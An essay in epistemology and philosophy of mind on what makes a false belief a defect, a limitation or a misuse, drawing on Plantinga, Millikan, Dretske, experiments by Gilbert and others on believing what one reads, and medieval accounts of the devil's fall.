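In *Warrant and Proper Function*, the philosopher Alvin Plantinga uses "warrant" to mean whatever turns a true belief into knowledge when there is enough of it. He argues that a belief has warrant only if the faculties that produced it were working as their design plan specifies. The design may come from God or from evolution. The plan doesn't depend on what is usual. If a nuclear disaster blinded nearly everyone, the few people who could still see would not have faulty eyes.

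Plantinga borrows an example of malfunction in which an ageing forest ranger tells whether the wind is blowing by listening to the chimes outside his kitchen. His hearing fails without his noticing, and he sometimes hallucinates the sound. When this happens on a still day, the defect in his hearing leads him to believe falsely that the wind is blowing. He has not misused any faculty, because he has done all that anyone could expect of him.

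Working faculties also need a suitable environment. Plantinga imagines a person with excellent faculties who wakes up on a planet near Alpha Centauri, where invisible elephants give off radiation that makes human beings believe a trumpet is sounding. She forms that belief when an elephant passes, and neither her faculties nor her use of them is to blame. Sosa similarly requires that a competent person also be in a proper situation.

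The third condition is that the relevant part of the design be aimed at truth. Suppose nine out of ten people with a certain disease die of it. A patient who knows this may still feel sure he will recover, because optimism improves his chances. If he dies anyway, his belief was false even though the mechanism that produced it worked as designed. If the illness had destroyed his optimism, he would have judged his chances correctly because of a malfunction.

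Plantinga puts Locke's professor in this group too, since the professor may have a defence mechanism that is working perfectly. But the professor may still be misusing his faculties. Plantinga says that people can sometimes correct their own belief-forming habits, as he does when he notices that a white coat impresses him too easily. The professor could correct for his pride in a similar way.

Finally, the design has to be good. An incompetent angel might try to make creatures with true beliefs but produce creatures whose beliefs are nearly all false, even though they work exactly as she designed them to, in the place she designed them for. Plantinga compares this to a refrigerator that was meant to stay at 33°F but was designed so badly that it varies between 70 and 85 even when it works as designed. Bacon's idols of the tribe could count as defects in this sense, because every human mind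 could match the human design plan and still be bad at finding the truth, which is one of the things the mind is for.

Plantinga's conditions concern knowledge, so a belief that fails one of them need not be false. In the elephant example, the belief would be true if a trumpet happened to be sounding nearby in a soundproof booth. Plantinga also doubts that anyone can define proper function without using related notions such as damage, purpose and design. If he is right, a definition can't settle disagreements about whether a habit of mind is a malfunction. Other philosophers have tried to use biology to define proper function.

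### How a working faculty can misrepresent

Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, takes the function of a biological mechanism to be whatever it did for earlier members of the species that explains why it spread. Hearts spread because they pumped blood, so their function is to pump blood, not to make noise.

Her main example is the male hoverfly, which hovers and darts after passing females. He turns away from his target and accelerates along a line that will intercept a female of the usual size and speed. The angle of his turn depends on where the target's image falls on his retina and how fast it is moving. If the image is 60 degrees off centre and moves at 100 degrees a second, he has to turn through 130 degrees.

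The fly reacts so readily that he also chases pebbles, midges and distant birds. Millikan distinguishes two rules that the fly has the function of following: turn in a certain way when a spot crosses his retina, and catch a female when he sees one. When he chases a pebble, he follows the first rule perfectly but fails to follow the second. Nothing inside him has gone wrong. This is a malfunction only in the loose sense that the turning mechanism spread by leading his ancestors to females, and it has led him to a pebble.

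A mechanism can keep its function even if it usually fails to perform it. Very few sperm reach an egg, but reaching one is still what their tails are for. Learning does not rule out error either. A rat that falls ill after eating something will avoid that taste afterwards. If soap is harmless to rats, a rat that eats some and then happens to catch an infection will avoid soap by mistake, even though its learning has worked as natural selection shaped it to work.

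Fred Dretske, another American philosopher, reached a similar view from a different starting point. He began with what he called indication, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004). One thing indicates another only if the other is really there, so there can be no false indication. That makes error hard to explain. If a belief were about whatever causes it, a woman who took a small fox for a cat would have a belief about a cat or a small fox, and it would be true. Dretske proposed that a representation is a state with the function of indicating something. Since things do not always perform their functions, a representation can be false.

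Dretske tested this with the example of bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the earth's magnetic field slopes downwards to the north, so these bacteria follow it down towards water with less oxygen, which suits them. An experimenter who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them up into water that kills them. The magnets work normally throughout. If their function is to indicate where the low-oxygen water is, they have indicated it wrongly, but if it is only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have indicated it correctly. The American Society for Microbiology's *How Magnetotactic Bacteria Power Biomedical Innovation* quotes a researcher who calls navigation only the "best guess" as to what the magnets are for.

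The same question arises about a frog that snaps at a lead pellet as it would at a fly. On Millikan's view, what a signal represents depends on both the system that sends it and the systems that use it. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* describes sender and users as having evolved together, so that each relies on the other to do its job. The frog's stomach benefited from the signal only when the frog swallowed food. Millikan therefore says that the signal represents food and is false when the frog snaps at a pellet. Karen Neander, who also explains representation by biological function, holds that the signal represents something small, dark and moving, which would make it true of the pellet.

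Dretske admitted that for simple creatures such as the bacteria there may be no right answer. He thought the case was clearer for an animal that can learn new signs of the same thing. If an animal learns to recognise a predator by its smell, shape and footsteps, the predator is what those signs have in common, so a false alarm is a real error. On Neander's reading, the frog makes no mistake about what is in front of it but still fails to get a meal. An action can fail by the standard that applies to it even when the perception behind it was correct.

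### An alarm that is usually wrong

The hoverfly chases pebbles because natural selection favoured a fast response over a careful look. We can show with a simple calculation why a good design might accept such errors. Suppose a detector has to decide whether to sound an alarm when the chance of danger is *p*. A false alarm costs *F*, a missed danger costs *M*, and being right costs nothing. If the detector sounds, its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it stays silent, its expected cost is *p* × *M*. Sounding is cheaper whenever

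*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

If a false alarm carries a loss of 1 and a miss carries a loss of 99, the detector should sound when the chance of danger is above 1 ÷ 100, or 1%. At a 2% chance, sounding has an expected loss of 0.98 and staying silent has an expected loss of 1.98, so the detector should sound. We should expect danger on 20 of a thousand such occasions.

| What the detector does | Times right | Times wrong | Total cost |
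|---|---|---|---|
| Always sounds | 20 | 980 false alarms | 980 |
| Never sounds | 980 | 20 misses | 1,980 |

The detector that sounds is wrong 98% of the time but costs about half as much as the one that stays silent. (It will be right more often across all its alarms if some of them respond to stronger signs of danger.) Someone who judged the detectors only by how often they were right would choose the more costly one.

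A false alarm at a 2% chance of danger does not show that the detector has a defect, because its threshold is the best one for the evidence it receives. The detector is limited, since it can't tell the 20 dangerous occasions from the 980 safe ones, but a sensor that could might use more resources than the false alarms waste. The error isn't a misuse either, because a detector with a fixed threshold cannot do otherwise.

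That verdict depends on the costs. If someone moves the detector to a factory where each false alarm costs 33, the threshold should rise to 33 ÷ 132, or 25%. At a 2% chance, sounding now has an expected cost of about 32, and staying silent about 2. Like the traveller near Alpha Centauri, the detector hasn't changed but no longer suits its surroundings.

Plantinga gives a similar explanation of perceptual illusions. A straight stick looks bent in water, and a designer could perhaps have given us eyes that correct for this. But the correction might have required more energy or a larger brain, which could have made the head too heavy to hold up easily. Augustine held that when an oar looks bent in water, the error lies in the judgement and not in the eye. For Plantinga, the judgement can also be working as the design plan specifies, as when a person who has never seen a stick in water believes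 that it is bent. The design allows her to learn, however, and after a few sticks she should know better. If she then carelessly thinks another one is bent, she is misusing her judgement.

People can also act on an alarm without believing that there is a fire. The calculation shows that someone who hears the alarm should leave the building, but not that she should believe it is on fire. She can leave while believing that the chance of fire is only 2%. If she has been told how the detector works and is still certain that there is a fire, she has made an error, even though missing a fire is worse than responding to a false alarm. A hoverfly probably can't separate action from belief in this way, and people sometimes can't either. Plantinga mentions William James's climber, who has to leap a crevasse to save his life and is more confident that he can than the evidence warrants. An accurate estimate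 of his chances might make him fall.

### Whether function depends on history

These accounts of error need facts about what a faculty is for, and Millikan holds that such facts always come from history. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* sets out a well-known objection to views of this kind. In the thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical copy of a human being. The copy would walk and talk just like the original, but he has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so on theories like Millikan's and Dretske's his brain states have no functions and his thoughts are not about anything.

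Suppose the lightning copies the clerk with the brain injury. The copy has the same damage and also writes 368 when asked for 27 × 14. If function depends on history, the copy has no defect, because nothing in his head was ever supposed to carry a 2. On that view, he hasn't even made a mistake about numbers. This is hard to accept, since a neurologist could find the same damage in both men and would want to treat them the same way.

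Defenders of the historical theory reply that they are describing what thoughts are, just as chemists describe what water is, and that people can recognise thoughts without being experts on their nature. Some add that a theory about real animals does not have to fit imaginary ones. Plantinga discusses a less fanciful case, from William Hasker, that raises a similar problem. A random mutation leaves a man called Geoffrey blind but able to sense magnetic fields, which he uses to find his way around the neighbourhood. Natural selection has not yet favoured this ability, so on the historical theory it has no function of its own. The same is true of any useful new mutation in the first animal to have it. Plantinga suggests that Geoffrey may have acquired a new design plan by chance, and says that if he has not, he knows where he is only in an extended sense.

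The main alternative, which Robert Cummins proposed in 1975, identifies a part's function with what it now contributes to the system it belongs to. On this view, the copied clerk has a working heart from the start. But malfunction becomes harder to explain, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. A gland too damaged to secrete a hormone contributes no hormone, so it is unclear why secreting one should still be its function. Some philosophers answer that abnormal functioning is statistically unusual functioning, but then the few sighted people left after Plantinga's nuclear disaster would have abnormal eyes.

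The historical theory better explains why a broken part is broken, and the history it requires can be short. Dretske thought that a state could also acquire a function through learning, when an animal comes to rely on it because it indicated something useful. The copied clerk could then acquire functions without an evolutionary history. After some months in an office where people corrected his totals, he would have habits that had survived because they gave right answers, and if one of them gave 368, it would have failed to perform its function.

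## Is judgement under our control?

Descartes thought that people can consider a claim and hold back from accepting it. A detector with a fixed threshold has no such ability, because it must give an alarm whenever the threshold is crossed, so a false alarm is not a misuse of anything. If Descartes was wrong about people, most false judgements are not misuses either. Philosophers have asked whether anyone can believe something at will. More recently, psychologists have run experiments on whether a person can even understand a claim without believing it.

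### Williams on believing at will

A man who badly wants his missing brother to be alive cannot come to believe it just by deciding to. David Hume took this to be a plain fact about human beings, which *Deciding to Believe Without Self-Deception* compares, as Hume understood it, to our inability to stop hiccups at will. Bernard Williams, a twentieth-century English philosopher, argued in *Deciding to Believe* that the connection between belief and truth makes believing at will impossible.

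To believe something is to believe that it is true. Suppose a man could believe at will that his brother is alive. He could then do so whether or not it was true, and he would know this. Afterwards he would have to think both that his brother is alive and that he had given himself this belief without regard to its truth. Williams held that nobody can think both things in full consciousness. Once the man remembers how he got the belief, he can no longer regard it as a belief.

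Williams's argument applies to fewer cases than it seems to. Bennett, in *Why is Belief Involuntary?*, agrees that there is something absurd in the idea of acquiring a belief the way one raises an arm. But he imagines a community whose members can do this but forget each time that they have, so they never face the conflict Williams describes. A person might not have to forget. A man could believe at will on Monday that his brother is alive, get a letter from him on Tuesday, and admit without conflict on Wednesday how the belief began.

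For the charge of misuse, it hardly matters who is right about this. Descartes needed only the power to decline to judge when we do not see clearly, and he never claimed that we can believe whatever we like. A man who says that he has no opinion on whether his brother is alive, because he has decided to wait for news, does not have to deceive himself. Williams's argument would apply if the man had just talked to his brother and tried to have no opinion anyway, since he would then have to think both that his brother is alive and that he does not believe it. Descartes can accept this, because he also thought that a clear enough perception compels assent.

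### Alston on indirect control

The American epistemologist William Alston argued that people have too little control over their beliefs for rules about belief to make sense. Many philosophers had held that a belief is justified if the believer breaks no rule in holding it. Alston objected that rules permitting, requiring or forbidding beliefs seem to make sense only if people have effective control, even if indirect, over what they believe. His objection rests on the old principle that nobody can have a duty to do what they are unable to do.

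Alston considered several kinds of control that people might have over their beliefs. He asked his readers to try to believe that the United States was still a British colony, and to imagine a huge reward for succeeding. They can't do it, nor can they choose whether to believe what they plainly see. He also discussed mixed evidence, which may seem to leave more room for choice, using the example of a military commander who has to act on some view of where the enemy is. He thought the commander adopts a working assumption, which is different from choosing to believe it.

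People can sometimes change a belief over months or years, as Pascal hoped an unbeliever would by going to Mass often enough. Alston thought this worked too rarely to support a system of rules. People do have some influence over their beliefs, because they can look for more evidence, listen to critics and train themselves to be less credulous. Alston accepted that someone who neglects these things may be to blame for a belief that results, but he denied that being free of such blame is enough to make a belief justified. Someone raised in an isolated community may have done everything one could ask of him and still believe its traditions on poor grounds.

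A defender of the misuse theory can agree that the man in the isolated community errs because of a limitation, since he lacks the means to do better. Alston's argument weakens the idea that assent itself is something we do well or badly by choice, but it still allows that we can be at fault for neglecting to inquire.

One response is to drop the requirement of control. Feldman and Conee, in *Evidentialism* (1985), describe a person who sees that the lights are on and can't help believing it. Her belief is involuntary but clearly justified. By the same reasoning, an involuntary belief could be unjustified, so an epistemologist may criticise beliefs without first deciding whether anyone chose them. But such criticism doesn't imply that the believer misused a faculty, just as a doctor who calls a heartbeat irregular doesn't imply that the patient misused his heart.

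### Control as responsiveness to reasons

Hieronymi agrees that believing is not voluntary but denies that people control only what they do voluntarily. A woman raises her arm because she thinks something counts in favour of raising it. She forms a belief by settling a question, such as whether the bakery is open, and only considerations that bear on that question can settle it. A prize for believing that the bakery is open has no bearing on whether it is, so she cannot form the belief for the prize, though she could raise her arm for one. She still controls the belief in a way that she does not control a blush, because she can say why she holds it and will give it up if she learns that today is a public holiday. Hieronymi distinguishes this kind of control from the kind people have when they manage their beliefs from outside, for instance by avoiding a persuasive friend.

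The epistemologist Matthias Steup goes further and holds that beliefs can be free in the way actions are. Most people could not bring themselves to drink a glass of bleach, because they have every reason not to, yet we still think that whether they drink it is under their control. Steup argues that if an action is free when it responds to reasons in the right way, a belief that responds to evidence in the right way should count as free too. The parallel is imperfect, because a threat to her children might get a woman to drink the bleach, while no threat would get her to believe that the United States is a colony. Steup can answer that beliefs respond to evidence as actions respond to threats and rewards, and that enough evidence would change her mind.

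On either account, a false judgement can still be the agent's own failure. A clerk who concludes that 27 × 14 is 368 has figures in front of him that show otherwise, and he normally responds to figures. But the misuse theory can no longer locate the fault where Descartes did, in a separate act of assent. Hieronymi's view of blame also removes the requirement that the clerk could have done otherwise.

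If control consists in responding to reasons, it also becomes harder to tell misuse of a faculty from other failures. A careless clerk and a clerk with a brain injury who both overlook a carried digit have both failed to respond to a reason. The difference must be that the careless clerk would have responded on most similar occasions, as Smith's raft of possibilities requires. But that shows only that he is competent, and competent people make some mistakes that are nobody's fault. A guest who mistakes a wax pomegranate for a real one has responded properly to the way it looks, so his error is not a misuse.

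### Attention, inquiry and checking

Locke thought our freedom lies in the decision to inquire, and some present-day philosophers defend a similar view. Salmieri and Bayer (2013), in *How We Choose Our Beliefs*, think Alston was wrong to assume that choosing a belief means choosing to assent to a specific proposition. If they are right, a clerk who decides to add a column of numbers carefully and believe whatever total he gets has chosen his belief, even though he never chose to believe that the total was 378.

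This approach keeps most careless errors within the misuse theory. Looking again, putting the invoice aside and asking a colleague are actions, and neither Williams nor Alston gives any reason to doubt that we control them. But people usually stop checking because they believe they have checked enough. The clerk feels sure of his total and sees no reason to go back over it. If he could not help believing that he had checked enough, his decision to stop rests on something he didn't choose. Leibniz had a similar difficulty in mind when he denied that we can make ourselves think of checking whenever we need to.

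A clerk can follow an office rule to work every sum twice even when he feels certain of his answer. People have the most control over checks that do not depend on doubt, so they have the least excuse for skipping them. Without such a rule, whether the clerk could have checked depends on whether something prompted him to.

### Testing Spinoza against Descartes

All these replies assume that a person can understand a claim before she accepts it. Spinoza denied this, and Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, set out to test his view against Descartes's. They compare the mind to a library. In Descartes's library, the librarian reads each new book and then gives it a red tag if it is fiction and a blue tag if it is not. In Spinoza's, only fiction gets a tag. Both systems work equally well when the librarian has time to finish. If someone interrupts her, the untagged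 book in Descartes's library is plainly unread, but in Spinoza's it looks like non-fiction. So if Spinoza is right, interruption should make people mistake false claims for true ones, and not the reverse.

In the first experiment, 35 women at the University of Texas believed they were learning Hopi vocabulary. A computer showed them 28 sentences, such as "A twyrin is a doctor", in which the supposedly Hopi word was invented. After most sentences, the word "true" or "false" appeared. On some trials, a tone sounded three-quarters of a second later, and the women had to press a button as fast as they could. Later they answered questions such as "Is a twyrin a doctor?" by choosing "true", "false", "no information" (for sentences the computer had not marked either way) or "never seen".

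| Sentence | Right, no tone | Right, with tone | Taken for the opposite, no tone | Taken for the opposite, with tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked true | 55% | 58% | 22% | 17% |
| Marked false | 55% | 35% | 21% | 33% |

The tone considerably impaired memory for false sentences but not for true ones, as Spinoza's theory predicts. When the women misjudged sentences they had never seen, they called them false more often than true (8% against 3%), so they were not simply guessing "true" whenever they were unsure. When they wrongly called a false sentence true, they took no longer to answer if a tone had interrupted them, so there was no sign that they felt less certain.

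The result is less solid than the table suggests. Each woman saw only two false sentences followed by a tone. The rise from 21% to 33% in false sentences taken for true matters most to the theory, but it just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = .067). Right answers fell by 20 percentage points, while "true" answers rose by only 12. The other 8 points went to the remaining answers, which one would not expect if an untagged sentence always looked true.

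A second experiment bears on whether people can withhold assent. Twenty women watched videos of smiling men and learned whether each man was really happy or only pretending. Sometimes they learned this before they saw the face, so they could have prepared to disbelieve the smile. Interrupting the women cut the rate at which they correctly identified false smiles from 65% to 35%, and Gilbert and colleagues found that advance warning made no difference. They concluded that people may be unable to put themselves in a sceptical frame of mind. But they had usable data from only 18 women, each of whom saw one interrupted false smile with a warning and one without, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the warning.

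The third experiment used no interruption. Thirty students learned facts about an imaginary animal called a glark, then judged statements about it as true or false. They rejected false statements 75.5% of the time if they had speed-read them about ten seconds earlier, and 83.1% of the time if they had not. Having judged a statement earlier did not have this effect, so repetition alone does not explain the difference. Since the students still rejected three-quarters of the false statements they had speed-read, any belief that reading produced was usually easy to give up.

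### Prison terms

Misremembering a label may not amount to believing a falsehood, so Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, looked at what people did with the information. In two of their three experiments, participants read reports about a criminal defendant and recommended a sentence. The reports contained statements they knew to be false, some making the crime sound worse and others making it sound more excusable. Some participants had to do another task while they read. In the other experiment, participants judged how much they liked a college student, some of them under time pressure.

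The essay *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?* reports the average prison sentences that participants gave. Those who could concentrate gave 7.03 years when the false statements made the crime seem worse and 6.03 years when they excused it. Distracted participants gave 11.15 and 5.83 years respectively, so the gap grew from one year to more than five.

Almost all of that growth came from the damaging statements, which added about four years to the sentence. The excusing statements took off only a fifth of a year. If distracted people automatically believe whatever they read, it is not obvious why false excuses had so little effect. Perhaps excuses matter less to sentencing in general, or participants could not go much lower for a robbery. Either way, the experiment is better evidence that distracted people punish people on the basis of false accusations than that they believe everything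 equally.

*Belief*, a later defence of the Spinozan view, uses the prison sentences participants gave to argue that information accepted under distraction functions as a belief, since people go on to reason from it. This is a fair reply to the critic who sees only confusion about labels. But a participant who could not remember whether a statement was false still had to name a number of years, and might have given the statement some weight without believing it.

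### Objections to the Spinozan reading

Gilbert and his colleagues used sentences that are almost uninformative when false. If a twyrin is not a doctor, it could be anything. In *Believe It or Not*, Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) suspected that this explained the results. Someone who learns that the sentence "George owns a television" is false can remember that George is unusual, and does not have to store the original sentence with a tag marking it false.

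Twenty Princeton undergraduates saw 48 statements about people in photographs, each marked true or false. Some statements were followed by a tone that the students had to classify as high or low. When the false version of a statement told the students little, as with "this person drinks tea for breakfast", this interruption again damaged memory for falsity but not for truth. When the false version was informative, the asymmetry disappeared. A believer in automatic acceptance could reply that the students first accepted every statement, and rejected it faster when they had something to put in its place. They had four seconds with each statement before the tone sounded, which is ample time to accept a claim and then reject it.

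The second experiment of Hasson and colleagues is harder to answer in this way. Sixteen students read a statement such as "this person thinks that things turn out for the best" and then had to decide quickly whether a string of letters was a word. If the statement had made them think of the person as an optimist, they should have recognised the word "optimist" faster. They took 626 milliseconds when they had read that the statement was true, 698 when they did not yet know whether it was true, and 721 when they had read that it was false. If people believed every statement they understood, their time when they did not yet know should have been close to their time for true statements, but it was close to their time for false ones.

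Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2013), in *Spinoza's Error*, tested the library comparison with trivia statements from three sources, one always right, one always wrong and one right half the time. Participants who knew beforehand how reliable each source was remembered the origin of true and false statements equally well, and better than participants who did not know. Knowing in advance did not help with statements from the source that was right half the time. This suggests that people mark both truth and falsity, as in Descartes's library.

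Street and Kingstone (2017), in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, offer another explanation of the original results. A distracted person may be undecided. If she has to answer, she will sensibly guess "true", because most of what people tell her is true. When they let participants say that they were unsure, the bias towards belief disappeared. The women in the vocabulary experiment could not say that they were unsure, since "no information" described what the computer had shown them, not their own state of mind. Their bias towards calling unseen sentences false is some evidence against a general habit of guessing "true", though people may guess differently about a half-remembered sentence than about an unfamiliar one.

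In *Thinking is Believing*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2014) defends a strong form of the Spinozan theory, on which merely having a thought that could be true or false is enough to make a person believe it. This happens by reflex, and the person's other beliefs cannot influence it. Rejecting the thought is a separate act that takes effort, which explains why distraction interferes with disbelief but not with belief. Mandelbaum accepts that this would make impartial deliberation impossible, since nobody would ever start from a neutral position.

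Mandelbaum's account of belief gives him a possible reply to the word-recognition experiment. He holds that belief comes in degrees, and that to entertain a claim is to raise one's confidence in it enough to affect behaviour, given suitable desires. A student who has only read that a man expects the best could therefore believe it less firmly than one who has also learned that it is true, and so recognise "optimist" more slowly. To test this, we would need to know how fast students recognise the word after an unrelated sentence, which the experiment did not measure. But the weaker the belief that comes with understanding, the harder it is to distinguish from merely having the idea in mind.

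The reflex also differs from Spinoza's view more than its name suggests, because he thought that a person's other ideas can keep her from accepting a new one. Gilbert's participants knew nothing else about twyrins, so Spinoza would have expected them to accept what they read. In other cases, he would have expected a person's knowledge to prevent belief. *Knowledge and Distrust May Go a Long Way*, a review of later research, reports that people can spontaneously and successfully reject false information. This is evidence against a reflex that operates regardless of what else a person believes, but it fits Spinoza's view.

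### From assenting to revising

These experiments show that people end up treating falsehoods as true more often when something distracts them, particularly if the falsehood gives them nothing else to remember. It is much harder to show what happens when people first understand a claim, because someone who accepted it for half a second and then rejected it may give the same answers a minute later as someone who merely considered it for half a second. The results also don't show whether rejecting a claim is a free act. Mandelbaum affirms that it is when he calls it active, and Spinoza would have denied it.

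If acceptance is automatic, however, people don't misuse a faculty by assenting, any more than they do by seeing an oar in water as bent, and the fault must lie in failing to revise. Mandelbaum mentions a similar reading of Descartes by the historian Alan Nelson, on which a person withholds assent from the claim that Santa Claus exists by picturing an empty North Pole, so that a contrary thought overwhelms the belief. This fits the First Meditation, where Descartes decides to pretend that his old opinions are false to counterbalance the force of habit. If acceptance is automatic, his rule of right use would still apply as advice about what to do after a belief has formed.

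Before we fault someone for failing to revise a belief, we still have to show that she had the time and attention to do it. The women in the vocabulary experiment cannot be faulted in this way, because they pressed the button on instruction. A judge can be if she answers messages while a witness is speaking and then sentences a man partly on a statement the court had told her to disregard. She may feel no doubt about the statement, just as Gilbert's participants did not hesitate over their mistakes. But she knows she was not listening properly, and she can read the transcript before she passes sentence.

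## What explains the misuse, and does the maker share the fault?

Suppose the judge who answered messages during the testimony knew that she ought to listen and was able to. If she failed to listen because her attention is weak, the misuse seems to come from a defect after all. If nothing about her explains the lapse, so that a judge exactly like her might have put the phone away, it looks like bad luck, and it is hard to see why she should be blamed for it. Anyone who attributes error to misuse needs an explanation that is neither a defect nor an accident.

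Christian theologians worked on this dilemma with a harder example. In their tradition, the devil was an angel who rebelled even though God had made him good, with a sound intellect and will, and placed him in good surroundings. The judge may have slept badly or picked up the habit from colleagues, but the angel had no such history. Wood (2016) sets out the difficulty in *Anselm of Canterbury on the fall of the devil*. If the angel's desires determined his choice, God is responsible, because God gave him those desires. If they did not, the choice seems to be something that happened to him.

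### Augustine on a cause that is only a lack

In *City of God*, Augustine says that the will is the origin of evil in changeable spirits. He argues by elimination, in chapters that an anthology reprints as *Augustine on the Origin of Moral Evil*. Whatever made the first evil will evil either had a will or did not. If it had a good will, it would not have made another will bad. If it had a bad will, that will would need its own explanation, and the will it corrupted would not have been the first. A will also could not have been evil from eternity, because evil exists only as damage to something good, so there must already have been something good to damage.

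Augustine also rules out the last possible cause of an evil will, a thing without a will, such as gold or a beautiful body. Gold is good in a modest way, and he denies that a good thing can produce an evil will. He places the fault of avarice in the man who loves gold too much rather than in the gold.

Augustine then imagines two men, alike in body and soul, who see the same beautiful person. One gives in to a desire he should resist and the other does not. The person's beauty, the men's temperaments and a demon's whispering can't explain the difference, because all of these were the same for both. Augustine concludes that the evil will has no efficient cause, meaning that nothing brings it about. Its cause is "deficient", a falling away from something better. He compares looking for this cause to trying to see darkness or hear silence.

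Augustine's comparison with darkness is less helpful than it sounds. Darkness is only an absence of light, but a room can still be dark for a reason, such as someone having closed the shutters. Augustine does say that a created will can fall because God made it out of nothing. But God made both men out of nothing, and the loyal angels too, so this explains only why a fall was possible. The example also assumes that two men could be alike in every respect and still choose differently. Someone who thinks that character and circumstances settle what people do will reply that Augustine must have left out some difference between them.

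On Wood's reading, Augustine held that the angels differed because God gave some of them the gift of persevering in the good and withheld it from the rest. Augustine could still call the devil's choice free, since it came from the devil's own desires and nothing outside him compelled it. Wood sides with the critics who think this account explains the fall only by making God responsible for it.

### Anselm on the devil's reasons

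In *On the Fall of the Devil*, a dialogue written between 1080 and 1086, Anselm asks whether the devil abandoned what he had because he did not will to keep it, or the other way round. According to Wood, Anselm held that God offered perseverance to every angel. If John offers Tom a horse and Tom refuses it, Tom's refusal is the only reason John has not given him one. Similarly, the devil lacked perseverance because he refused it.

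The devil turned it down because he wanted something else that he could not have at the same time, not because he disliked it. Anselm doesn't say what he wanted, but thinks it was a real good, which God later gave to the angels who had stayed loyal. God had given every angel two inclinations, one towards justice and one towards its own benefit. Both are good, and neither determines the will. The devil followed his inclination towards benefit when his inclination towards justice should have restrained it.

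Anselm's account weakens the dilemma considerably. Suppose the clerk signs without checking because he wants to get home to his children. That wish isn't a defect, but it explains why he signed and shows that he didn't sign by accident. It doesn't explain why he followed this wish rather than his sense of duty. Anselm's student asks why the sinner wills as he does. The teacher replies, in the translation quoted in *Gradations of Volition in St. Anselm's Philosophical Psychology*, that he wills only because he wills, and that the will is "its own efficient cause, so to speak, as well as its own effect." Katherin Rogers, whom Wood quotes, defends this answer. She says we can give the reasons for each option, but nothing earlier explains why the devil preferred one to the other, which makes his choice mysterious but not contradictory.

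Wood thinks there is still something to explain. If a man could either accept a fortune or jump from a twentieth-storey window, and he jumped, nobody would be satisfied to hear that he was free to do so. If he gave up the fortune for a piece of cake, saying that he wanted the cake would be true but uninformative. Anselm saw part of this problem. He argued that the angels did not know that God would actually punish them, because an angel who was certain of it could not have willed his own misery.

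Wood also rejects Scott MacDonald's explanation that the fallen angels failed to attend to their belief that God is the highest good. MacDonald says that failing to attend is not a positive action, so it needs no positive explanation. His example is a father who goes for coffee with a colleague because his promise to take his children to the park slips his mind. That lapse is believable, but Wood compares the angel's lapse to that of a museum visitor who tries to steal the *Mona Lisa* because he happens not to think about the guards.

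Wood's own proposal borrows a graph from the economics of consumer choice, with perseverance on one axis and the forbidden good on the other. Each curve joins combinations that an angel would find equally satisfying, so its shape shows how much of one good he would give up for more of the other. A straight line marks the combinations he can have if he uses all of some limited resource, which might be attention. He chooses the point where that line just touches the highest curve he can reach. God sets both the shape of the curves and the slope of the line at the creation.

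Wood points out that we can draw this graph so that the fall is extremely unlikely, which best clears God of blame, or so that the angels start on the brink of falling, which makes the fall easier to understand but makes God look more responsible for it. Similarly, outside theology, the better an agent's original make-up explains his misuse, the more responsibility seems to fall on whoever gave him that make-up. Human beings can often explain their misuse by their own earlier choices instead, as when a clerk has let himself become careless, but an angel has no earlier choices that could explain his first one.

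### Aquinas's carpenter

Thomas Aquinas stated the dilemma in the thirteenth century in his *Summa contra Gentiles* (translated as *Of God and His Creatures*). A bad act comes from a defect in whatever produces it, so there must be a defect in the will before the first sin. If the defect is natural, the will always has it and would always go wrong, but people do sometimes act well. If it is voluntary, it is already a sin and needs a further cause. Barnwell explains in *The Problem with Aquinas's Original Discovery* that Aquinas couldn't escape the dilemma by moving the defect to the intellect, because he held that ignorance excuses a wrong act or at least makes it less serious.

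Aquinas therefore needed a defect that a person brings about voluntarily but without fault. His solution, which the philosopher Jacques Maritain considered one of Aquinas's most original discoveries, appears in *On Evil* with the example of a carpenter and his ruler. The carpenter does nothing wrong by not always holding his ruler, but he goes wrong when he starts to cut without it. In the same way, nobody has to keep the moral rule in mind all the time, and nobody could. Not attending to it is an absence but not a privation, and it becomes a fault only when the person makes a choice without it. Aquinas says the inattention needs no cause beyond the freedom of the will, which can act or not act.

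This seems right about the clerk, who does nothing wrong at breakfast by not thinking about the office's checking rule. But Barnwell argues that the account fails on both readings of "not attending".

Suppose first that the person isn't thinking of the rule. Barnwell's example is a man who commits adultery. An hour earlier he was innocently not thinking about the rule against it, and he is still not thinking about it when he acts. Something would have had to bring it to mind. If he is prompted by recognising that the act is wrong, he is already considering the rule, contrary to what we supposed. If he should instead question every act before he does it, Aquinas is asking a great deal, and the earlier innocent lapse no longer matters, because the man's whole fault is that he didn't ask at the time. Some readers have objected that the man could have thought of the rule. Barnwell replies that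 a passer-by could also have shouted it at him, and that we still need to explain how the man could have thought of it there and then with nobody shouting.

Alternatively, the man has the rule in mind and chooses against it. He is then plainly at fault, but Aquinas would be contradicting himself by saying both that the fault lies in failing to choose by the rule and that it doesn't. Barnwell considers limiting the innocent lapse to times when nobody could break the rule anyway. For example, a runner in the fifteenth mile of a marathon makes no use of the rule against adultery and is not to blame for that. This is true, but it doesn't help explain how anyone comes to sin.

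Aquinas avoids an endless series of sins, each needing an earlier one, because on his account something innocent comes before the first. But he doesn't explain why the carpenter went on to cut, and his appeal to freedom explains it no better than Anselm's teacher did. Still, his example is better than Barnwell allows in one respect. A trained carpenter doesn't have to foresee that a particular cut will be crooked, or examine everything he does, because picking up the saw reminds him of the ruler. The office's rule can work the same way, because signing an invoice is an occasion that is easy to recognise.

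If the clerk remembers the rule when he picks up his pen and signs anyway, he has misused his judgement, and his wish to get home explains why. If he doesn't remember it, Barnwell's objection applies again, and we can fault him only for neglecting to form the habit, as Leibniz would. For that to be his fault, the rule must have occurred to him earlier, at a time when he could have practised it.

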